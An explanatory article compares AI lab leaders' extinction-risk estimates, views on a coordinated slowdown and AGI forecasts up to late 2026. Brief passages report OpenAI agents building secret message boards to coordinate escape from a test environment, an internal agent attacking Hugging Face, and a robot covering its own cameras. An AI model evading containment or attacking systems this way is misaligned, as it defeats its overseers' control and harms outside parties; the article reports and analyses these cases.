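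This is a good argument that catastrophe is possible, but it doesn't establish how likely it is. Amodei called misalignment a risk with "a measurable probability" but didn't measure it. Nor did he say in the essay how much of his 25% estimate comes from misalignment and how much from terrorists, dictators and other threats. He wrote that nothing in the essay was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", and that with decisive action "our odds are good".

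The coverage left out much of that caution. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei was warning of an imminent "real danger" of civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, noted that Amodei had voiced all of these concerns before, but that his language was now starker and some of the dates had changed. Kahn also saw a sales pitch in the essay, because Anthropic sells reliability to businesses and Amodei repeatedly credited its "constitution", the document of values it uses to train Claude, with reducing the risks. Kahn did not think this made Amodei insincere.

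### Hassabis declines to guess and Musk gives a number

Hassabis's position moved least. In October 2023, shortly before Britain's international AI safety summit, he told the *Guardian* that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change and must not be as slow to respond. He suggested starting with a scientific panel like the one that advises governments on the climate, and perhaps one day adding an equivalent of the agency that inspects nuclear programmes. Both comparisons suit a danger that experts can study and governments can manage, so they are less alarming than the 2023 statement's comparison with nuclear war.

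On Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025, Hassabis refused to give a p(doom) because a figure would imply a precision nobody has. He said only that the risk was "non-zero" and probably not negligible. Calling it probably not negligible separates him from sceptics, since anyone who thinks a catastrophe is possible would call the risk non-zero.

Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, took the same position in August 2026. "It's not zero," she told Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, and anything beyond that would be "just me guessing". Ibrahim had signed the 2023 statement, and said it would still be "irresponsible" not to talk about existential risk. The interview appeared the day after Hassabis stepped down as chief executive, so the company's message on this question stayed the same after the change in leadership.

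Musk was more willing to give a number. In March 2024 he told the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, that there was some chance AI would end humanity, and that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field, on 10 or 20%. That October, at an investment conference in Riyadh, he gave the same range for the chance that AI "goes bad". AI could go bad without ending humanity, so either his estimate of extinction had fallen or, more probably, he was speaking loosely.

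Musk gave these estimates while running a lab that adds to the competition. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he argued that an AI trained to be as curious as possible about the universe would want to preserve people, because a universe with humans is more interesting than one without. He offered this as his best idea for safety, but it is a weak one, since scientists are curious about mice and still experiment on them.

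By 2026 the hopeful side of his message was more prominent. Royle described him as consistently painting a utopian picture, and quoted his claim that "money won't matter in 2036" because AI and robots would make goods very cheap. He can hold both views because a 10 to 20% chance of disaster leaves an 80 to 90% chance of something better. Ibrahim thought nobody could predict either outcome that precisely.

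### The stated probabilities

In 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The table adds these figures to the older ones from Legg and Amodei. Neither Hinton nor Hubinger runs a lab, but their estimates are unusually specific.

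| Speaker | Date | Event | Time horizon | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2011 | Extinction, if developers build human-level AI badly | About a year after human-level AI | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Amodei | October 2023 | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | None stated | 10–25% |
| Musk | March 2024 | AI ends humanity | None stated | 10–20% |
| Musk | October 2024 | AI "goes bad" | None stated | 10–20% |
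| Hinton | December 2024 | Extinction | Three decades | 10–20% |
| Hassabis | July 2025 | p(doom), not defined | None stated | "Non-zero"; no figure |
| Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | 25% |
| Altman | July 2026 | AI kills everyone | None stated | Probably won't happen; no figure |
| Ibrahim | August 2026 | Extinction | None stated | "Not zero"; no figure |
| Hubinger | 2026 | Extinction | One decade | Over 10% |

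Most of these rows cannot be compared because they cover different events. Amodei's 25% includes outcomes that most people would survive. His figure for extinction would be 5%, below Musk's range, if a fifth of his bad outcomes end in extinction, and 20%, the top of that range, if four fifths do.

Hinton and Hubinger give similar-looking numbers for the same event, but over different periods. If the danger were the same every year, Hinton's 10 to 20% over thirty years would be roughly 3.5 to 7% per decade, making Hubinger's figure at least about one and a half to three times as high. The danger is unlikely to be constant, though. If it arrives mainly with superintelligence, the comparison depends on when each man expects superintelligence.

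Only Legg's estimate assumes that AI is built badly. The numbers are also less exact than they look. According to Axios, people inside a lab may use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear it like a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash.

### Job losses come to the fore, then recede

The leaders had talked about job losses for years. Altman said in 2015 that "my job is to help people destroy jobs", and in 2023 he told *The Atlantic* that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop". In 2025 Amodei was more specific, predicting that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the same year that the industry should "be straight up" about the groups it might displace. Early in 2026 Suleyman, who now heads Microsoft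 AI, said AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months.

By mid-2026 several of them had retreated, though not all for the same reason, as Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* documented. Altman told Reuters that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". Suleyman stressed that he had said "tasks" and not "jobs", which was true, though the distinction would have reassured few office workers when he first spoke. Lehane objected to the warnings themselves, calling some of the conversation "not necessarily responsible" because such ideas have consequences.

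Gizmodo attributed the change to public opinion. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, more than half of Americans feared that AI would put someone in their household out of work. Local campaigns were blocking data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public. Public opinion explains Lehane's remarks better than Altman's, because Lehane was talking about the effect of the message, while Altman was admitting that a prediction had not come true, which a forecaster should do whatever the public thinks.

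Amodei repeated his prediction in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos and in his essay. The prediction runs to about 2030, so a calm job market in 2026 doesn't refute it. But he has been too early before. Kahn recalled that in early 2025 Amodei expected AI to write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. That proved largely true at Anthropic, but most other businesses had reached only about 20 to 40% by January 2026.

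Job losses did not replace extinction in Amodei's warnings, since he warned of both in the same essay. They came closer to replacing it in Altman's warnings, because his 2024 and 2025 essays still discussed jobs but no longer discussed extinction.

### The size and direction of the split

In early 2023, Altman's public language was at least as grim as Amodei's. Their statements later diverged mainly because Altman's changed. Amodei's estimate stayed within or at the top of his 2023 range, and he wrote that Anthropic aimed to keep its message the same whether or not risk was in fashion. That account flatters his own company, but his estimates are consistent with it. Hassabis's position did not change, and Musk kept his estimate while talking more about abundance.

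The gap was widest in January 2026, when Amodei published 20,000 words on how AI could go wrong and Altman's latest long essay ended with the wish that humanity might pass "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully" through superintelligence. The two may have differed less in belief than in tone. Altman's remark in July 2026 that AI probably won't kill everyone is consistent with any estimate below 50%, including Amodei's 25%. None of the four has withdrawn the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe.

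The gap began to narrow in April 2026, again because Altman shifted his position. In early September, *Axios interview* (Allen, 2026) described Altman's message as a "sobering siren". By mid-September he was naming "two ways AI progress could go very badly", according to *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026).

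## Which leaders never joined the extinction warnings?

Mark Zuckerberg has had an AI lab since 2013, longer than Altman, Amodei or Musk, and he has never joined their warnings. Yann LeCun, whom he hired to start it, spent a decade arguing that the warnings were mistaken. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Arthur Mensch of the French lab Mistral have all downplayed the danger at some point. A survey that covers only the people who signed the 2023 statement therefore overstates how worried the industry's leaders are.

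### The quarrel of 2017

When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical", according to Obsolete. He said that machines serve people by default and would keep doing so "unless we really mess something up". He compared people who feared AI to someone in the 1800s worrying that planes might one day crash. People built planes first and made them safe later, he argued, and nobody would have built one if they had started with safety. The comparison assumes that people survive a failure and can fix its cause, but Altman had argued a year earlier that a superhuman machine might leave no one alive to do so.

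In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation. About a week later, a viewer of a live Facebook broadcast asked Zuckerberg about such warnings. He said he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called this "pretty irresponsible". He argued that slowing AI down would delay its benefits, such as preventing car accidents and helping doctors diagnose disease. Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about the subject and that "his understanding of the subject is limited".

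Zuckerberg and Musk had discussed the dangers of AI over a dinner that Metz describes in *Genius Makers*. Zuckerberg's researchers told Musk that DeepMind's systems were useless outside the games they had learned, and that people could shut one down as easily as a car. Musk answered that AI was improving so fast that it could go from harmless to dangerous before anyone noticed. Metz reports that Zuckerberg also had a business motive for inviting Musk, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world.

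Zuckerberg has since come to share Musk's view of how fast AI will advance. By August 2026 he was writing that people would have superintelligence "in the next few years".

### LeCun's case at the Munk Debate

LeCun made his best-known case against the warnings at the Munk Debates in Toronto on June 22, 2023, three weeks after the extinction statement. He and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Their opponents were Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton.

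LeCun argued that chatbots know little about the physical world and cannot really plan, because they learn from text. He thought a dangerous machine would need a different design, which nobody had yet produced. He expected engineers to give such a machine objectives and limits it could not override, and to make it safer by degrees, as they had done with jet engines. He also thought it would have no wish to dominate, because that urge comes from our evolution as a social species and has little to do with intelligence. If criminals used AI, he argued, the police would have better AI.

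Bengio and Tegmark's argument did not depend on the abilities of 2023's chatbots. Bengio agreed that these chatbots lacked important abilities, but he thought researchers might add them within years or a couple of decades, and nobody yet knew how to make the resulting systems safe. A machine can be dangerous without wanting to dominate, because having a goal that people obstruct is enough. A criminal with a new pathogen may need to succeed only once, while defenders have to develop a treatment and get it to everyone.

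The main disagreement is over whether engineers can write limits that hold. The cleaning robot in Amodei's 2016 paper, which covers its own cameras, shows how such limits can fail. LeCun expected engineers to solve this kind of problem once they had a real design to work on, as they normally do. His opponents thought that might be too late if the system was smarter than its makers.

Audience support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. The side that gains votes wins a Munk debate, so LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, won. Like the 2023 statement, the motion included no probability or date.

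LeCun's premise about planning has held up worst. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* reported that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards to coordinate a break-out from a test environment, and rebuilt the boards after the company deleted them. LeCun could answer that an agent can hack well and still understand little about the physical world, but the danger he discounted in 2023 did not require that understanding.

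LeCun's motives are easier to defend, because he dismissed large language models in much the same terms as he does now while Meta employed him and spent heavily on them. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, mentions in passing that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. That company is a bet against large language models, so it suits him to call them harmless dead ends.

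### Open models and "personal superintelligence"

Zuckerberg went from mocking the danger to proposing a remedy for it. In July 2024, when Meta released its Llama 3.1 models, he published a letter supporting open-source AI, meaning models anyone can download and modify. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote that open source would keep power from being "concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" and let people deploy the technology more safely.

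Zuckerberg's letter separated unintended harm from deliberate misuse. He classed most of the "truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios" as unintended harm, and argued that open models were safer in this respect because outsiders could examine them. He argued that large institutions could counter misuse because they have more computing power than the criminals they face. He also acknowledged that selling access to models was not Meta's business, which meant that giving them away cost Meta much less than it would cost OpenAI or Anthropic.

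Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the argument depends on each release being safe when it happens. Zuckerberg accepted this in principle. According to Fortune, he said on a podcast that year that open-sourcing AI might not be safe if its capabilities changed significantly.

Zuckerberg came closer to that point in a letter of July 30, 2025, in which he said superintelligence was "now in sight". He wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" and warned against AI as "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". He also wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A year earlier, he had presented openness mainly as a safeguard.

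### The essay of August 2026

On August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg published his longest statement on the subject, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He called it "surprising that the discourse from many developing AI is so filled with doom" and said he did not understand why anyone who believed such things would "rush to build that future". This is a fair challenge to Altman and Amodei, who usually answer that somebody less careful would build it anyway.

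The essay nevertheless has a section on existential risk, in which Zuckerberg describes the concern that AI might gain enough control to put "humanity in peril" and does not call it hysterical. He disputes what would cause that peril. He says most labs hope to perfect a single benevolent superintelligence, which he considers impossible because people want incompatible things. He would give everybody their own agent, so that millions of agents with different loyalties keep one another in check. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they ought to lose, but if everyone had one, he expects courts would be fairer than they are now. In his view, the most dangerous thing a lab can do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) identifies concentration of control as the biggest risk in his account.

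Two good lawyers produce a fair trial because courts have judges and rules. A balance between agents also needs defence to keep pace with attack. Zuckerberg admits there are few precedents for judging how likely a biological attack is, and says that Meta should change its strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Platformer objected that he never explains how his framework would handle a harm nobody can recover from, such as an engineered pandemic. The essay also proposes other measures, including controls on physical materials and faster approval of treatments, but these might not work in time against the first attack.

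Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for his theory, and he acknowledges the problem. He writes that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt, and so outweigh everyone else while using a fraction of the world's computing power. He proposes that labs spend "the significant majority" of their computing power on what people ask for, and only enough on self-improvement to stay competitive. By his own figure, this may not help, because a self-improving AI with a hundredfold gain that nobody else shares needs only about 1% of the computing power to match the other 99%. His proposal works only if the gains spread quickly to the machines that serve people.

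Fortune (2026) reported that Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, called Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and asked governments to help bring about a pause. Within Meta, Dawn Song, its vice president of AI research, had joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in signing a July statement that asked the US government for a framework for slowing development.

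### The market argument against a slowdown

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. Zuckerberg answered in a September 15 post on X, arguing that labs already have the reasons and the means to be careful.

Zuckerberg (2026) argued that labs earn more by aligning their models, because people won't use agents that are misaligned with them. He predicted that trust and alignment would become the abilities that set rival products apart, so any lab neglecting them would fall behind. He also argued that labs face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, and that any lab that sees a problem can stop by itself. Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months, and "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would", he said, as quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*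 (2026). He added that labs could hire independent evaluators without waiting for an agreement. Later that month he told NBC News that there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right", according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

He is probably right about harm to the user. An agent that leaks its owner's messages or empties their bank account will lose customers quickly, and a lab that fixes this is also doing alignment work.

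The main reply is that a product's price leaves out costs that fall on people outside the transaction, which economists call externalities. An agent that helps its owner design a pathogen is aligned with its owner, but the people it endangers are not customers who can cancel a subscription. Zuckerberg's August essay defines alignment as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours", within "legal and safety boundaries". Those boundaries protect outsiders, but customers have little reason to pay for them. Customers also have no say over models that are not yet on sale. The OpenAI agent that attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer was an internal model that was supposed to be confined to a test environment.

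Liability exists to close this gap by making a company pay for damage to people who never bought anything. Meta's own record is mixed evidence that it works. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of states that it had misled consumers about its platforms' potential harm to children. Tech Policy Press also points to a New Mexico case in which a judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards repairing harm, on top of an earlier $375 million penalty. Zuckerberg could cite these sums as proof that liability works, but they also show that companies can be made to pay only after the children have grown up.

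Liability is weakest for the largest harms, since a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion runs a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the firm's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, a hundredth of that. If the damage is extinction, nobody is left to sue. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), a reply to opponents of regulation, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants AI companies to be liable but denies that this is an argument against regulating them. Somebody still has to write the liability law or work out how existing law applies to AI.

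Zuckerberg wrote in his essay that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". If so, a lab that delays alone gives up that lead, and it will delay less often than it would if its rivals did too. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, though he doesn't trust Amodei to referee it. Meta's delay shows that a lab will sometimes wait on its own, but not that it would wait as long as the danger required.

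Zuckerberg had conceded some of this in August, when he wrote that if a self-improving system showed any sign of harmful behaviour, "then we should coordinate and adjust appropriately". His disagreement with Amodei is therefore partly about whether this has happened yet. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests were harmful, but he could argue that they were not improving themselves.

Zuckerberg does not object to every joint promise. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea for the pact AI companies signed at the White House on September 29 came out of a conversation he had at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that he then drafted it. In *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) calls the text toothless and thinks Meta is now strong enough to drag its rivals' standards down. A voluntary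 pledge that doesn't slow any company down is consistent with what Zuckerberg told NBC.

### Microsoft, Nvidia and Mistral

Nadella is hard to place because his answers depend on the question. In February 2023 he told CBS that "runaway AI, if it happens, it's a real problem", and that the way to prevent it was to use powerful models first where humans are "unquestionably" in charge. That June he told *Wired* that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". He said the industrial revolution had come much later to the parts of the world where he grew up, and that he wanted AI to bring abundance to eight billion people. The two remarks are compatible if he thinks careful use will keep AI under control, but he has not said how confident he is of that.

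Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, signed the 2023 statement while running a start-up, Inflection AI, and joined Microsoft the following year. In November 2025 he announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that serve people and stay within limits that people set. A few weeks later he said that Microsoft would stop developing any system that threatened to escape human control. He has kept his concern about the risk and now uses it to describe what his company will build. This is also good marketing, though keeping the promise to stop could be expensive.

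Huang does not run a frontier lab, but he sells the labs most of their chips, and a slowdown would cost him sales. He told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology, which was "no different than how microwaves work". In the same profile he said that "No A.I. should be able to learn without a human in the loop", a stricter rule than most labs now accept for their research on self-improvement. On the day of Zuckerberg's post in September 2026, Huang told a conference that companies should pause if they notice a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety "a false choice" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

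Mensch, a former DeepMind researcher, has rejected the premise more bluntly than any of them. "The whole A.G.I. rhetoric is about creating God," he told *The New York Times* in 2024, adding that he was an atheist and so did not believe in AGI. In 2025 he said he worried more about people losing their skills by relying too much on AI. Mistral sells open models to European businesses and governments that want an alternative to American labs, so strict rules on powerful models could hurt it more than its richer competitors. Like Huang, he has a commercial motive for rejecting the warnings, though either could still be right.

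### What the heads of Chinese labs have said

The heads of China's leading labs have talked a lot about building AGI and little about whether it could kill people. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek mainly discussed research, open models and the pursuit of AGI in long interviews with the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 and 2024. Yang Zhilin, founder of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has also spoken mostly about how to reach AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told his company's conference in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and only the first step toward superintelligence, and that in the last stage AI would improve itself and surpass people. Wu presented that stage, which Amodei describes as a danger, as a reason to invest.

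Zhipu, led by Zhang Peng, went furthest in its written commitments. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, it joined Western labs in promising not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep severe risks below set thresholds. Meta, Microsoft and Mistral made the same promise, so signing it does not show that Zhang fears extinction.

Several things discourage these men from saying more. Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised China's financial regulators in October 2020. Within days, the authorities halted the share sale of his company Ant Group, and he largely disappeared from public view for months. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials were advising leading AI entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States, which hosts many of the podcasts and hearings where leaders make such statements. The subject is not forbidden, since official Chinese guidance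 on AI safety lists the loss of human control among AI's risks. An executive who leaves the subject to officials may be frightened, unconcerned or merely prudent.

### How the count changes

Of the five people who have led the main Western labs (Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg), only Musk signed the call for a six-month pause in spring 2023. In September 2026, all but Zuckerberg backed a coordinated slowdown. If he is excluded, support rose from one in four to unanimity, which looks like complete convergence. With him included, the majority changed sides, but the range of positions did not shrink because there was still at least one leader on each side. The two proposals also differ, since halting training is a bigger step than pacing it.

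Zuckerberg hardly changed his position on this question. In 2023 most of his rivals did not want a slowdown either, and he became the exception when they changed their minds.

His view of the danger itself did change. In 2016 he called fear of a takeover "more hysterical", but ten years later he wrote about "the singular superintelligence we fear". This narrows the gap over whether such an outcome is possible, though probably not over how important it is. In the same essay he wrote that falling behind in AI would "almost certainly" be a bigger national security problem than any specific issue in its development, whereas the 2023 statement ranks the risk of extinction alongside nuclear war.

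The heads of the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot could change the result more than he does. If they are added to the tally, support for a coordinated slowdown could be anywhere from four in nine to eight in nine, because the remarks above don't show whether any of them supports one.

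## Have their forecasts of AGI moved closer together?

Zuckerberg and Musk have argued about the danger of AI since 2017, yet by 2026 both expected machines smarter than people within a few years. A decade earlier, the leaders who would name a date were at least seven years apart, and Altman would not choose between ten years and a hundred. By late 2026 their dates fell within about two years of one another. This apparent convergence depends partly on what kind of machine each leader has in mind, because they are forecasting different ones.

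### What each leader is forecasting

*AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) explains that a system can be general without being clever. A pocket calculator beats anyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models would attempt almost anything, often badly, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, counts them as AGI because of that breadth. Ben Goertzel, who was working on AGI in the 1990s when colleagues thought it a subject for cranks, tried OpenAI's newest model in September 2026 and found that it still lacked a creative spark.

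Hassabis has the strictest definition of AGI among the lab leaders. He wants a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all", including the creativity of great scientists and artists (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that this is DeepMind's consistent view. In October 2026 he proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system with only the information Einstein had would have to come up with relativity (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon'*).

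Amodei's "powerful AI" would be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. It could arrive before Hassabis's AGI because it may have gaps in its abilities, or after it because it has to run in such large numbers. Musk usually means AI smarter than any one person, and sometimes AI smarter than everybody combined. OpenAI's "automated researcher" only has to do research, so it could lack other abilities, such as composing a symphony.

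Legg's forecasts show how a definition can move a date by years while the forecaster's view stays the same. In a late 2025 interview with the broadcaster Hannah Fry, he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an agent that can do the mental work most people typically do. Full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Counting from 2028, that would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034.

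A few weeks later Hassabis said "five to 10 years", or 2031 to 2036. His Google DeepMind colleague Legg had given 2028, but for a less capable system. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean what Legg calls "full AGI", and their dates for that nearly coincided.

A leader who defines AGI loosely enough can say it has already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Declaring AGI no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, so Brockman could use the term freely. Siegler concluded that it had become a marketing term.

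### The forecasts, 2015 to 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the company's plan for an AI "research intern" by September 2026, as The Decoder reported, and for a full AI researcher by March 2028. Altman wrote that "we may totally fail at this goal". A dated goal for a particular job is easier to check than a forecast of AGI, though OpenAI decides what counts as an intern.

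Altman has also kept talking about AGI itself. In the summer of 2026 he said on a podcast that it was very close and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to 龙's article *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

Hassabis changed his forecast most during 2026. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report by 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), tracks his forecasts from April to October, as they shortened from "three to five years" to "two to three years". He kept the same definition of AGI throughout, so he had changed his mind about the timing. In May 2023, he had said that human-level AI could be "just a few years" away but might take up to a decade, according to Bove's *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’* (2023).

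In the table, forecasts run from the date of each statement, and "a few" means three. The January 2026 remarks by Amodei and Hassabis come from a transcript published by the World Economic Forum.

| Leader | Date | Words used | System meant | Date implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | February 2015 | Ten years or a hundred, hard to say | Superhuman machine intelligence | 2025–2115 | His blog |
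| | May 2023 | "Conceivable" within ten years | AI above expert level in most fields | Perhaps by 2033 | OpenAI blog post |
| | September 2024 | "A few thousand days", maybe longer | Superintelligence | About 2032 | "The Intelligence Age" |
| | January 2025 | Probably "during this president's term" | AGI | By January 2029 | Bloomberg interview |
| | October 2025 | Two dated goals | Research intern, then full AI researcher | September 2026, then March 2028 | The Decoder |
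| | Summer 2026 | Very close | AGI | Imminent | 龙 |
| Amodei | August 2023 | "Two or three years" | AI that seems like an educated person in an hour's talk | 2025–26 | Podcast interview |
| | October 2024 | "As early as 2026", or much later | "Powerful AI" | 2026 or later | "Machines of Loving Grace" |
| | February 2025 | "2026 or 2027", almost certainly by 2030 | "Country of geniuses in a datacenter" | 2026–27 | Statement on the Paris AI summit |
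| | January 2026 | "One to two years", maybe a little longer | AI better than people at everything | 2027–28 | World Economic Forum |
| Hassabis | February 2015 | "Decades away" | Any AI worth worrying about | 2035 or later | Remarks to reporters |
| | May 2023 | "Just a few years", or up to a decade | Human-level AI | 2026–33 | Bove |
| | 2025 | 50% by the end of the decade | All human cognitive capabilities | 2030 | World Economic Forum |
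| | January 2026 | "Five to 10 years" | The same | 2031–36 | World Economic Forum |
| | April 2026 | Very likely within five years | The same | By 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| | June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | The same | 2029–31 | 澎湃新闻 |
| | October 2026 | Two to three years | The same | 2028–29 | 澎湃新闻 |
| Legg | 2011 and 2023 | 50% by 2028 | Human-level AI | 2028 | Interviews |
| | Late 2025 | 50% by 2028 | "Minimal AGI" | 2028; full AGI 2031–34 | The Decoder |
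| Musk | June 2017 | "2030 to 2040" | AI better than people at everything | 2030–40 | Twitter post |
| | July 2020 | Less than five years | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | By mid-2025 | New York Times interview |
| | May 2022 | Surprised if not by 2029 | AGI | By 2029 | Twitter post |
| | July 2023 | Five or six years | Superintelligence | 2028–29 | xAI launch event |
| | April 2024 | Next year, or within two | AI smarter than the smartest person | 2025–26 | Podcast interview |
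| | January 2026 | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | AI smarter than any person | 2026–27 | Talk at Davos |
| Zuckerberg | June 2015 | A goal for the next five to ten years | AI better than people at senses, language and general cognition | 2020–25 | Facebook Q&A |
| | July 2025 | "Now in sight" | Superintelligence | None | Open letter |
| | August 2026 | "In the next few years" | Superintelligence | About 2029 | "The Future is for Everyone" |

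### Amodei and Hassabis at Davos

Forecasts made in different years to different audiences are hard to compare. In January 2026, however, Amodei and Hassabis answered the same questions in a session called "The Day After AGI" at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. The moderator was Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, who had also chaired a conversation between them in Paris a year earlier. She began by reading each man his old forecast.

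Amodei had predicted that by 2026 or 2027 a model would do everything a person could, at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields. He now thought that forecast would not be "that far off". He expected AI companies to build models good at coding and AI research and use them to produce the next generation faster. Some of his engineers had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. He thought models "might be six to 12 months away" from doing most, maybe all, of a software engineer's work from start to finish. Chip manufacturing and training time would slow this process, so he could imagine it taking a few years, but he found it "very hard" to see how it could take longer.

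Hassabis said he was "on the same kind of timeline" as before. He agreed that coding and mathematics would be easier to automate because answers in those fields are easy to check, whereas a new chemical compound may need a time-consuming experiment. He also thought today's systems lacked one or two ingredients, above all the ability to come up with new questions or theories instead of solving existing problems. He doubted that the self-improvement loop could fully close in every field, and said that closing it might require AGI first.

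His two figures don't fit together well. He gave even odds of AGI by the end of 2030, but his range of five to ten years starts in 2031. He may have given the range loosely, or he may have been slightly more cautious than his even odds suggested.

Amodei thought he and Hassabis disagreed mainly about how fast the loop would close on coding. When Minton Beddoes asked what would have changed by their next meeting, Amodei told her to watch AI systems building AI systems, and Hassabis agreed. Because they accept the same test, their forecasts can be expected to converge once the evidence comes in. Both also said they would prefer Hassabis's slower timeline.

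Press reports sharpened the contrast. Kahn wrote that Amodei had told a Davos audience that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, but left out the qualifiers "might" and "most, maybe all" that appear in the transcript. Kahn also quoted Hassabis as saying in a separate talk that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. LeCun, also at Davos, repeated his view that large language models would never reach human-level intelligence.

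### Measuring the spread

One way to measure the gap is to take the midpoint of each leader's range and subtract the earliest midpoint from the latest. Altman's 2015 range is too wide for a midpoint to mean anything. In 2023 he described only what was conceivable, so the table shows that statement in brackets and the calculation leaves it out.

| Leader | 2015–17 | 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
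| Altman | No view | (2033) | 2028, for an AI researcher |
| Amodei | None given | 2026 | 2027 |
| Hassabis | 2035 or later | 2029 | 2029 |
| Legg | 2028 | 2028 | 2028, for minimal AGI |
| Musk | 2035 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Zuckerberg | A goal, not a forecast | None given | 2029 |
| Gap | Seven years or more | Three years | Two years |

The gap clearly narrowed between 2015–17 and 2023. The further narrowing from three years to two is too small to mean much, because it depends on which statements are compared. The gap widens to about five years if Legg's entry for late 2026 is full AGI, and to three if Altman's entry is Brockman's claim that AGI has already arrived.

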